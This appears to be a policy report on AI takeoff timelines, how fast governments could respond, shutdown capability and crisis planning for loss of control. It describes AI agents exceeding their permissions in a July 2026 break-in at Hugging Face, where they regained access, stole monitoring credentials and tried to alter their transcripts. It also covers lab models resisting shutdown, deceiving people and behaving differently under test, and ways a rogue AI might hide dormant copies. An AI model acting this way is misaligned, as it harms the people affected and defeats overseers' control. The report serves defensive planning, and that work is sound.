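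METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a slower forecast, with a median date of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research. Its model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's, and does not rely on AI fully automating coding or developing superhuman research judgement. It appeared in February, before the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic. In most of its simulations, research output grows 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035, so even this slower course would bring drastic change.

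AI could also become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it became superhuman in general, which would give people more time to adapt. The case for slower progress is strong enough that 2027 is not a settled date. But that case rests largely on weaknesses in current models, which developers are working hard to remove.

### How long would governments have?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, speeds up the last century's events tenfold to illustrate how little time officials might have. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour limit would have led to a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

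The table shows how long some real responses took. The last column shows how much AI progress each delay would allow, measured at today's pace, if AI were improving ten times faster.

| Response | Time taken | Equivalent AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| US officials order all civilian aircraft to land on 11 September 2001 | about 40 minutes after the second crash | 7 hours |
| The US and Soviet governments settle the Cuban missile crisis | 13 days | 4 months |
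| Congress passes a bank rescue after Lehman Brothers fails in 2008 | 18 days | 6 months |
| US drug regulator's advisers meet on the Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine | almost a month after the trial results | nearly 10 months |
| METR studies acceleration at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 2 years |
| The European Union turns its proposed AI Act into law | more than 3 years | more than 30 years |

The order to land was quick because officials had the authority to give it and every pilot knew how to carry it out. The vaccine meeting was slower even though thousands of people were dying each week. One reason may be that the regulator must announce such meetings 15 days ahead.

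Finding out that something has happened can take longer than deciding what to do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, so the delay probably did no harm. In a fast takeoff, the same delay could use up most of the time available to respond.

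Suppose a government needs 113 days to establish that a takeoff is under way, 18 days to pass an emergency law and seven days to enforce it. The response lag is then 138 days, or about four and a half months.

| Response window | What happens with a lag of 138 days |
|---|---|
| Three years | The government has time to fail, learn and try again several times. |
| Six months | It acts about six weeks before the window closes, if nothing goes wrong. |
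| Three weeks | The window closes before the government knows there is a problem. |

The 18 days cover only one legislature. If several countries had to agree, the six-month case would probably fail too.

The window is also shorter than the takeoff, because a response can't start until someone has seen a sign. In the 17-month example, the pace of progress doubles after about nine and a half months. An observer who noticed then would have seven and a half months before the pace reached ten times its starting level. If confirming the observation took 113 days, less than four months would be left. By then each doubling would be much quicker, and the ninth would take only about two weeks. Even a takeoff that lasts more than a year could therefore end with a stage in which events move faster than any of the larger responses in the table.

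### Signs to watch for

A takeoff and a loss of control would have different signs. For a takeoff, Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the share of research contributions that come from AI and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Some companies voluntarily publish some of this information, but current reporting laws either do not properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify which figures to report.

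Testing models from outside becomes less useful as the models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. One reason is that a benchmark cannot measure further progress once models reach its top score.

For loss of control, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts first list *indicators*, behaviours that would suggest a threat, and then look for *indications*, evidence that they are happening. There are seven indicators:

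- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to obey.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable users or human operators.
- **Deception:** causing people to believe false things, including by leaving facts out.
- **Self-preservation:** acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or human help beyond what people have allowed.
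- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that fitted the training but causes harm in a new situation.
- **Drift:** gradually losing safe behaviour over repeated use and updates.

A scale from 0 to 5 then rates how serious the evidence is. At level 1, the behaviours appear only in research. At level 3, several incidents in real use show the same pattern, and level 4 involves widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. Control has already been lost by then, so level 5 comes too late to be a warning, and any useful response has to start at a lower level.

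Researchers had documented all seven behaviours by February 2026, without a catastrophe. Seeing one of them is therefore weak evidence that disaster is near, and a policy of stopping development whenever one appeared would halt work constantly. Changes in how often they occur and how severe they are should be more informative. The July break-in at Hugging Face, during which the agents also tried to alter their own transcripts, arguably met some of the level 4 criteria, though it was one incident rather than a widespread pattern.

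A lack of warning signs would be weak evidence of safety. Some models change their behaviour when they detect a test, so the most dangerous system might show the fewest signs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think loss of control would most likely emerge gradually. That would allow more time to respond, but people might get used to each small step.

### Would a warning shot change anything?

To change policy, a warning shot must come while prevention is still possible, and the harm must be visible, sudden and surprising enough to change people's minds. People must blame AI for the harm and conclude that they want less AI development rather than more. Somebody must also have a workable policy ready.

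Many plausible incidents would fail at least one condition. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 a less sophisticated attack on the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the United States, and Americans noticed at once. A pandemic created with AI's help would certainly be visible, but investigators might never establish AI's role. Governments might also respond by using more AI to develop vaccines.

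Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to frontier AI development, argue in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) that society would probably misread a warning shot or fail to act on it. In laboratory tests, models have already deceived people and tried to escape, and the public barely reacted. Each incident seemed minor or contrived, and a slightly worse one later would no longer seem new. They also expect any clear disaster to come from a fairly weak AI, because a superintelligent one would not make a clumsy mistake that people could survive. Developers could then blame a criminal who misused the system, or say that a smarter model would have refused to help.

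Even a major disaster may not lead people to take obvious precautions. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that experts could not rule out a laboratory leak as the origin of COVID-19, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted. They contrast this with the 1967 Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and redesign it. AI developers usually cannot trace a model's bad behaviour to a faulty part, so they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare.

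The argument is persuasive about any single incident, but less so about a series of them. If a warning shot had to meet seven independent conditions and had a 70% chance of meeting each, it would change policy only about 8% of the time. With ten warning shots, the chance that at least one would change policy rises to 58%. The conditions are not in fact independent, and repeated incidents could make people either more alarmed or more complacent. Still, a takeoff lasting years leaves room for many warning shots, while one lasting months might allow only one or two. The claim that a clear disaster would come only from a weak AI also depends partly on speed, because a slower takeoff would have a longer middle period when systems could do serious harm but were still likely to make mistakes.

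Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a shock can produce a strong response if people have prepared one. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials had already wanted to invade. The Cuban missile crisis had a better result, with the United States and the Soviet Union setting up their hotline and signing a treaty banning most nuclear tests within a year. Diplomats had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, so much of the work was already done when the crisis made both governments more willing to agree.

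## Could AI systems be shut down once a crisis had begun?

*Shutdown capability* is the technical means and legal authority to stop an AI system, a data centre or a network quickly. A company can usually stop an AI system that runs only on its own computers, if its staff notice a problem and decide to act. Nobody has a reliable way to stop a system that has copied itself around the world. The further a system has spread, the more people have to agree to a shutdown and the more damage the shutdown does to everything else.

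| What people shut down | Who can do it | How quickly | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | The developer's engineers | Minutes, if they have the tools and permission | Research and products that use the model |
| One company's AI service | The company's managers, or a government with power over it | Probably minutes to hours, but longer to find every copy | Customers' software, perhaps including hospital or bank systems |
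| A data centre | Its owner and the staff on site | Minutes after the decision | Everything else on the same computers |
| A national network | The government and the telecoms companies | Under an hour in Egypt in 2011 | Payments, deliveries and many public services |
| The world's networks | Many governments and companies together | Unknown | Much of the world economy |

The most common reason to expect a shutdown to fail is that an AI system can have copies in many places. Leading models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, as Vox points out, so closing one may not stop them. Data centres also have batteries and generators that keep them running when mains power fails. Once people have downloaded a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained system, its developer cannot recall it.

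Gruetzemacher expects that if closing one data centre isn't enough, closing two or three probably won't be either, because the system is likely to have spread widely. The authorities would then go almost directly from closing one data centre to restricting much of a country's computing.

People are slower to shut down AI systems they depend on. A hospital that uses AI to schedule staff and order drugs needs another way to do both before switching the AI off. In the gradual scenario that Gruetzemacher describes, people rely on AI systems for so long that they lose the skills to manage without them and cannot agree to turn them off, even though shutdown is still technically possible.

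Governments have shut down the internet across whole countries. In January 2011 the Egyptian government, facing mass protests, ordered internet providers to disconnect. Nearly all of the country's networks went offline within half an hour and stayed off for about five days. But one provider, which served the stock exchange, stayed online for the first few days, and some people got through by dialling foreign providers over ordinary telephone lines. A capable AI system would presumably look for similar gaps.

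### The July 2026 break-in

The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face is the best real test so far of whether AI systems can be shut down during a crisis. About 700 agents attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were taking a test of hacking ability and looking for ways to score higher. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

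| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff traced it to the hacking test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. |
| 5 July | After a service in the test environment failed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed. |
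| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet. |
| 11 July | Agents first obtained data from inside Hugging Face's systems. |
| 13 July | Agents took their last recorded action there. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 19 July | Another alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face and blocked the test completely. |
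| 23 July | Staff reported that they had shut down all work using the main model and its close relatives. |
| 29 July | Staff found one more version of the model still running and shut it down. |

Hugging Face ended the break-in itself, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to act. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it closed the weaknesses, removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, posted by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes, quotes the company's later finding that the agents had been inside for about two and a half days. Fortune (2026) reports that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, but an attacker that can make thousands of attempts in a weekend can succeed even if most of them fail.

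The defenders needed AI too. Hugging Face used it to detect the intrusion and then to analyse the agents' actions in hours instead of days. The safeguards on commercial models blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran a downloadable Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. A government that switched off AI services in an emergency might also deprive its own investigators of tools they needed.

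OpenAI's first alert came 14 days before the agents got into Hugging Face, so detection was early enough. Staff were slow to work out what it meant and decide what to do, and they began stopping the tests for good 22 days after the alert. The mistake is easier to see in hindsight, since odd behaviour is normal in a hacking test. Stopping the run that triggered the alert might not have prevented the break-in, because later runs with the same model could have done the same thing.

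The response on 19 July still took five and a half hours to begin. In that time agents obtained 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. An attacker trying to keep control might have used those credentials to hide its activity from the people monitoring it. At 17:34, three minutes before staff began stopping the runs, an agent solved its assigned task.

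OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff are unsure whether an alarm is real. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes of spotting worrying behaviour. In the most serious cases, it expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A needless pause loses only some research time. The company is also building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers the alert.

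OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they got into Hugging Face. Even if that is true, future agents may behave differently. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Would a system accept shutdown?

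An AI system can resist shutdown without fearing death, because almost any task is easier to finish if the system is still running. A system trained to persist may therefore treat a shutdown as another obstacle to its task. OpenAI had trained the main model in the July incident to be highly persistent. Its agents seem to have been pursuing better test results rather than their own survival, and staff could end the runs once they decided to.

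In laboratory experiments, some models have tried to prevent people from shutting them down. The situations were artificial and the models had little real power, so the experiments are good evidence that this can happen but weak evidence of how often it would matter in practice. A model in a laboratory can do little to stop an engineer from turning off the computer, but it would be much harder to shut down if it could copy itself elsewhere or take over the controls the engineer would use.

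Microsoft has tried to address shutdown in advance with a draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (Reuters, 2026) links the draft to growing concern in the industry. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page document is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond.

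The rule that models should accept shutdown is a form of prevention, since it has to shape the model before any crisis. It could remove one cause of failure if training made models follow it reliably. But a model that could recognise tests might accept shutdown only during them. The rule also doesn't address stolen copies or customers who cannot manage without the system.

A shutdown mechanism should therefore work without the model's cooperation. Gruetzemacher argues that if something disables the mechanism, the system should disconnect by default, as a reactor shuts down when it loses power.

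### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher recommends different kinds of shutdown depending on whether the AI system is working against the people trying to stop it. In an *accidental* loss of control, no system intends to escape. For example, many AI agents might compete for electricity or money so fast that they exhaust the supply before anyone can step in. In an *adversarial* loss of control, a system deliberately undermines human control and adapts to whatever people do.

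Circuit breakers suit accidents because they interrupt the feedback that makes the problem worse, then allow a quick restart. But a quick restart would give an adversarial system another try. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends escalating measures, which officials authorise one at a time and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The table gives examples of both.

| Scale of the response | Accident: circuit breakers | Adversary: escalating measures |
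|---|---|---|
| Up to one facility | Automatic kill switches, limits on how fast AI can act, steps that need a person's approval | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| Networks and computing across a country | Emergency shutdown orders, division of the network into separate parts | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, joint action with other countries |
| Power and other critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

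The last row is mostly for adversaries. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally a bad idea at that scale, because a false alarm would do too much harm. A possible exception is a crisis in which people can no longer carry out a shutdown themselves.

Responders may not know which kind of emergency they are in, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not explain how to tell. The July agents deliberately got around barriers, which looks adversarial, but they did so to solve a test. A sensible approach would be to trip the circuit breaker first, because it is quick and fairly cheap, and delay the restart until someone has established the cause.

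Gruetzemacher would use each level of shutdown only when the incident would do at least roughly as much damage as the shutdown. If the emergency is uncertain, the damage it threatens must be greater, because a shutdown does harm whether or not the emergency is real. Under the rule for acting on uncertain alarms, the threshold probability that the emergency is real equals the harm the shutdown causes divided by the harm it would prevent.

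Suppose cutting off a national network for three days costs $30 billion and would prevent $300 billion of damage. The government should act if it is more than 10% sure the emergency is real. If the shutdown would prevent only $30 billion of damage, the government would need to be certain the emergency is real just to break even.

Backup systems that halved the harm from the shutdown would lower the 10% threshold to 5%. This is one of Gruetzemacher's main arguments for resilience. Cutting off power on a large scale would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, and leaders are more likely to order it in time if they know people can survive it.

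### Removing the threat

If people contain an AI system but restore the network before removing the system, they face the same threat again, and the system may have learned from its first attempt.

Something similar happened in July, when OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service, closed the route that agents had used, and restarted the tests. Agents found another route within about a day. Then on 19 July, agents running on a different model used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator control. A threat can therefore return even if every copy of the original system is gone.

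An AI system that deliberately resisted removal would be harder to remove. It might hide dormant copies on home computers and phones, set to restart when news reports suggested that restrictions were ending. It might also persuade or deceive the people trying to delete it. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" while technicians check them, but they would find little sign of a dormant copy.

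The surest method is to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the network and computing hardware. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do either unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. After a few quiet weeks, a hidden AI system would look the same as a deleted one, and the pressure to turn everything back on would be enormous.

### Three last resorts

If a hostile AI system had already spread around the world, local shutdowns would not be enough. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, examines three actions the United States might take alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes that the system threatens humanity or the survival of the US government, so even very destructive measures are worth considering.

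The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an *electromagnetic pulse*, a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At full strength, the pulse would put about 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut its strength tenfold, and data centres may be especially well shielded. Nobody can find out how much equipment would break without setting off a real pulse.

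A single explosion would affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse would exceed three-quarters of its full strength over only about 100,000. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States, an area of around 8 million square kilometres, would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would also have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and nobody knows how long that takes.

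An electromagnetic pulse might hurt people more than the AI system. It would probably damage power grids, which both people and the AI depend on. If the system had backups or shielded robots, it could recover while its opponents had no electricity or telephones.

The greatest danger of using a nuclear electromagnetic pulse against a rogue AI is nuclear retaliation. Other countries would detect the American missiles taking off and could not distinguish them from a first strike unless the United States had convinced them beforehand. Their leaders would have minutes to decide whether to believe the American explanation. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option, and that cutting the power to particular data centres would be better if people knew where the system was.

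The second option is to shut down the internet, which has no central switch. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it:

- **Stop the routing.** The internet consists of many networks that tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest providers withdrew that information at once, nearly everything would become unreachable. However, most of them are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might undo the change.
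- **Turn off the address book.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 central servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI system could simply use the numbers.
- **Disconnect the cables.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would carry some of the rest.

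None of these would delete the AI system. People would still have to find and remove it, and coordinate that work without the internet.

The third option is to use other AI systems against the rogue one. One type of tool, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would look for the rogue system and delete it. A hunter/killer AI might need so much independence to succeed that people could lose control of it too. Its advantage is that it could use whole data centres legitimately, while the rogue system would have to steal computing power wherever it could. Vermeer finds these tools more promising than the other options but highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them only to remove a system that had already been contained, because they could not immediately cut off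 its power or computing.

Vermeer suggests combining the options, starting with the tools, then restricting the internet, and using the pulse only if all else fails. The tools come first because they would need the network to reach infected machines. But he doubts that even a combination would be enough, and concludes that preventing such a crisis is paramount.

Vermeer's conclusion is convincing for the case he studied, which is close to the worst possible. He deliberately left out local shutdowns and action that countries had agreed on in advance, so his results do not show that those would fail. He recommends preparing for joint action. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises that tested part of the problem, in which people playing senior US officials respond to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Vermeer also did not compare methods of prevention.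 If a crisis cannot be stopped once it has begun, effective prevention is more valuable, but that is not evidence that any particular method works.

### Deterrence and delay

Even an unreliable shutdown might be useful if it discouraged an attack. Gruetzemacher argues that credible containment and strong resilience would make a takeover harder to plan, and so could deter an AI system from attempting one. This would work only if the system could predict the response and weigh its chances. It might reasonably doubt that leaders would cut off their own country's power, which is another reason to make sure people could survive an outage.

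Deterrence could backfire, though. A system that knew about a shutdown plan would have a reason to stay hidden until it could disable the plan. Gruetzemacher also notes that a system that expects to be replaced soon may take large risks. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a country that does not attack can expect to survive, whereas developers routinely retire AI models that have done nothing wrong. The threat of shutdown may work better on developers, because a company that could lose its main product for a month has a good reason to prevent trouble.

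The argument that shutdown gives people time is stronger, because it does not depend on what an AI system believes. If a takeoff is still under control, a company can pause a training run so that people can examine the model, then continue later from a saved copy, though it loses money and perhaps market share. But the pause slows only that company. If a competitor is two months behind and keeps going, a three-month pause does little to delay the takeoff.

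If an AI system is copying itself, the time gained by destroying copies depends on how fast it spreads. If the number of copies doubles every day, it would recover from the loss of 90% of them in only about 3.3 days. Slowing the spread can gain more time. If damage to the network lengthened the doubling time from one day to ten, the number of copies would double in ten days instead of growing about a thousandfold.

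A partial internet shutdown could help a great deal even if it only slowed the AI system. Responders would have to use the extra days to find and remove its copies, so they would need a way to communicate without the internet and a removal method that works.

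## What can be planned before a crisis so that the response is not improvised?

An emergency that lasts a few days leaves no time to pass a law, install a backup radio network or find out who can switch off a particular data centre. Contingency planning means doing this work beforehand, when there is more time.

### What a plan settles in advance

| What planners settle | What tends to happen otherwise | Where it saves time |
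|---|---|---|
| Who watches for which signs, and whom they must tell | The people who see a sign keep it to themselves or tell someone with no power to act | Detection |
| The threshold for declaring an emergency | Officials argue about whether this is one | Verification and decision |
| Who can order what, and who replaces them if nobody can reach them | Lawyers look for a legal power while ministers wait for one another | Decision |
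| Tools, such as off switches, backups and spare equipment | Engineers build them during the crisis | Action |
| Contacts, and ways to reach them if normal networks fail | Responders hunt for telephone numbers | Every step |
| Rehearsals | People find the plan's mistakes while using it | Every step |

Planners gain most by working on the slowest step. In the earlier example, a government needs 113 days to establish that an AI takeoff is under way, 18 days to pass an emergency law and seven to enforce it. Passing the law beforehand would cut the total lag from 138 days to 120. Requiring developers to report the signs within 30 days would instead cut it to 55. Doing both would cut it to 37, which is still too slow for a three-week window.

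A useful plan also covers what to do when nobody is sure. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for its most serious alarms does this. A plan that only tells officials to hold a meeting saves little time, because they still have to decide what to do.

A government can misuse powers granted in advance, as Egypt's did when it cut off the internet during the 2011 protests. Time limits and a quick court review would reduce this risk, and would add little delay if the review came after the first order.

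### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Smith and colleagues ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former US government principals or staff, and most of the others were analysts at RAND. Each group spent two hours playing the role of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a security crisis.

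In the first half, a huge cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second half is set a week later, after intelligence agencies have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread worldwide and started taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

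Players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI system, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A president can hardly mobilise against a country while asking it for deep cooperation, so blaming the wrong party in the first week could rule out the response needed a week later.

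Players in all four runs therefore wanted a way to trace AI attacks quickly. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that developers will have to help with the tracing, because OpenAI itself found the link to its agents.

They also looked for *no-regret* options, which make sense whoever is to blame. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Such steps allow time for verification, as a short trading halt does, though isolating a data centre costs its customers more.

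Much of what players asked for did not exist, or they did not know whether it did. They doubted that the government could shut down connected machines on a large scale. They wanted to know which infrastructure to unplug first, and had to start from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Every group wanted backup systems for essential services, a way to attack the rogue agents and a back channel to China set up beforehand. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed for all this coordination.

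Players disagreed openly about the public's role. Some thought civilians should help by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others objected that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Two groups discussed the question and neither settled it, which is a good reason to settle it before a crisis.

Exercises like RAND's are good for finding gaps in preparation. If experienced officials ask for a list that nobody can provide, that gap is real however likely the scenario is. But the exercise doesn't measure that likelihood or test whether the capabilities players wanted would work. Many players thought a rogue AI might be nearly impossible to stop, but in RAND's scenario it had already spread everywhere. The team also adjusted the scenario between runs, so the four runs were not exact repetitions. It plans to run the exercise again with players who have some of the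 missing capabilities, which would be a better test of whether those capabilities help.

RAND designed the series on the assumption that AI's effects are too uncertain for the US government to manage mainly through policy made in advance. Smith and colleagues expect policy to develop through crises instead. This is plausible as a political forecast, but it is not evidence that prevention would fail if a government tried it.

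### When does the emergency start?

In the July 2025 RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They also found that developers' safety frameworks took different approaches to escalation, and that there was no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs were best.

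If people agree on a threshold before a crisis, they have a duty to raise the alarm when it is crossed. Without one, they have to argue about whether there is an emergency while the time to respond runs out, and whoever raises the alarm takes a personal risk, since a false alarm could be expensive and embarrassing.

A plan probably needs more than one threshold, because measures that do little damage need less evidence than destructive ones. It could require a developer to preserve its records and telephone a government duty officer after one unexplained incident, but require much stronger evidence before anyone closed a data centre. The 0-to-5 scale of warning signs described earlier could provide these thresholds, but only if somebody with authority promised to act at each level.

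Detection also relies heavily on developers' own tests and monitoring, though they have the most to lose from an alarm. Somani and colleagues note that there is little independent checking and that anyone can modify an openly available model without being observed. They recommend that governments consider mandatory incident reports and protect employees who speak up, and that developers write escalation rules and practise them regularly. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, so even a well-chosen threshold is of little use if nobody detects that it has been crossed.

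### The UK's influenza plan

A detailed plan can fail because it is for the wrong event. Influenza topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, so officials prepared for an influenza pandemic. The pandemic that came was COVID-19, and the preparations had not allowed for its spread by people without symptoms. Telling people with a cough to stay at home does much less good when people without one are spreading the disease. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) judge that this gap in the preparations made the response ineffective.

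That verdict is a little harsh, because masks and gloves stockpiled for influenza were useful against COVID-19 too. But the case still supports the point Mengesha and colleagues draw from it, because general capabilities carried over to the new disease, while assumptions about how it would spread did not. An AI plan written for one rogue model in one data centre could fail in the same way if the trouble came from thousands of small agents, or from systems a hospital could not manage without.

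### Planning for capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues propose planning for AI crises without first predicting which one will happen. Their method, *capability-based planning*, comes from defence and homeland security. Planners collect a wide range of scenarios, list the capabilities a government might need, and check each one against each scenario.

The choice of scenarios strongly affects which capabilities planners prioritise. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a national list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which biased the list towards terrorism. To avoid this, Mengesha and colleagues vary three features in each class of crisis. For loss of control, the features are whether the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. Each feature has two options, which gives eight kinds of scenario. They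 do the same for AI-enabled biological attacks, AI-enabled cyberattacks and dangerous concentrations of power.

A capability combines an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". The raters ask three yes-or-no gating questions, then give two scores from 1 to 3. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers, and the capability is cutting off that computing power. The answers below are illustrations, not ratings from the study.

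| Criterion | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this? | Yes |
| Deployable | Could a competent government do it in time without special preparation? | No, if it lacks legal power over the cloud company |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes, if nobody else can stop the copies |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | 3, or less if there are copies elsewhere |
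| Externalities | How much harm would it do to other people? | 2, because other customers lose service |

A government then chooses a rule for ranking the capabilities. A cautious government might count the scenarios in which a capability is applicable, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and does no more than moderate harm. A government worried mainly about extinction might count only the worst scenarios. Because the ratings stay separate, a government can change the rule without rating everything again.

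Coordination seems to help in nearly every crisis but rarely changes its course. In the pilot, mobilising the right institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of the crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use met it in 32%, the highest share.

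The most striking result concerns loss of control, where some scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a single gap could defeat the whole response. If the 12 were equally reliable and failed independently, each would have to work about 94% of the time just to give the response an even chance:

*0.944¹² ≈ 0.5*

Governments would also struggle to improvise. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a generally competent government could do without preparation was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentrations of power. It was under 40% for biological attacks and cyberattacks, where existing agencies could handle part of the response.

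These figures come from a very small pilot. The research team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and assigned the ratings itself instead of asking a panel of experts. It says it does not hold the results strongly. More capabilities could turn out to be necessary, since nobody has yet rated the other 52. The all-or-nothing conclusion may also be too pessimistic, because a yes-or-no question about necessity does not measure the value of a partial response. Slowing the spread of a rogue system can be worth a lot even if nobody can remove it.

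The full grid of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios has 1,820 combinations, so the main obstacle to a better study is the amount of experts' time it would take. Even a complete study would lack an essential part of a plan, the triggers for action, because the method only identifies what a government should be able to do.

### If-then commitments

In an *if-then commitment*, a developer or government names a danger threshold and promises to take a particular protective measure if AI reaches it. People who disagree about when that will happen can still agree on the promise. The commitment works only if the threshold is clear, the measure is adequate and somebody can check whether the promise has been kept.

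Anthropic's advance planning faced a test in November 2026, when the company announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Its earlier policy was firmer than the current one. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. A rewrite in February 2026 separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), says of the industry recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

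It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, accepts that honesty about such limits is better than promises a company won't keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

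A company can meet the threshold in two ways. Its models could become capable of replacing all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the earlier rate, with automation of research plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if better software and more computing power together used to bring a ninefold gain each year, the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9²).

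Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the company's position changed over the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|
| August | AI progress at the company has accelerated by a factor of less than two. |
| 26 October | The company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. |
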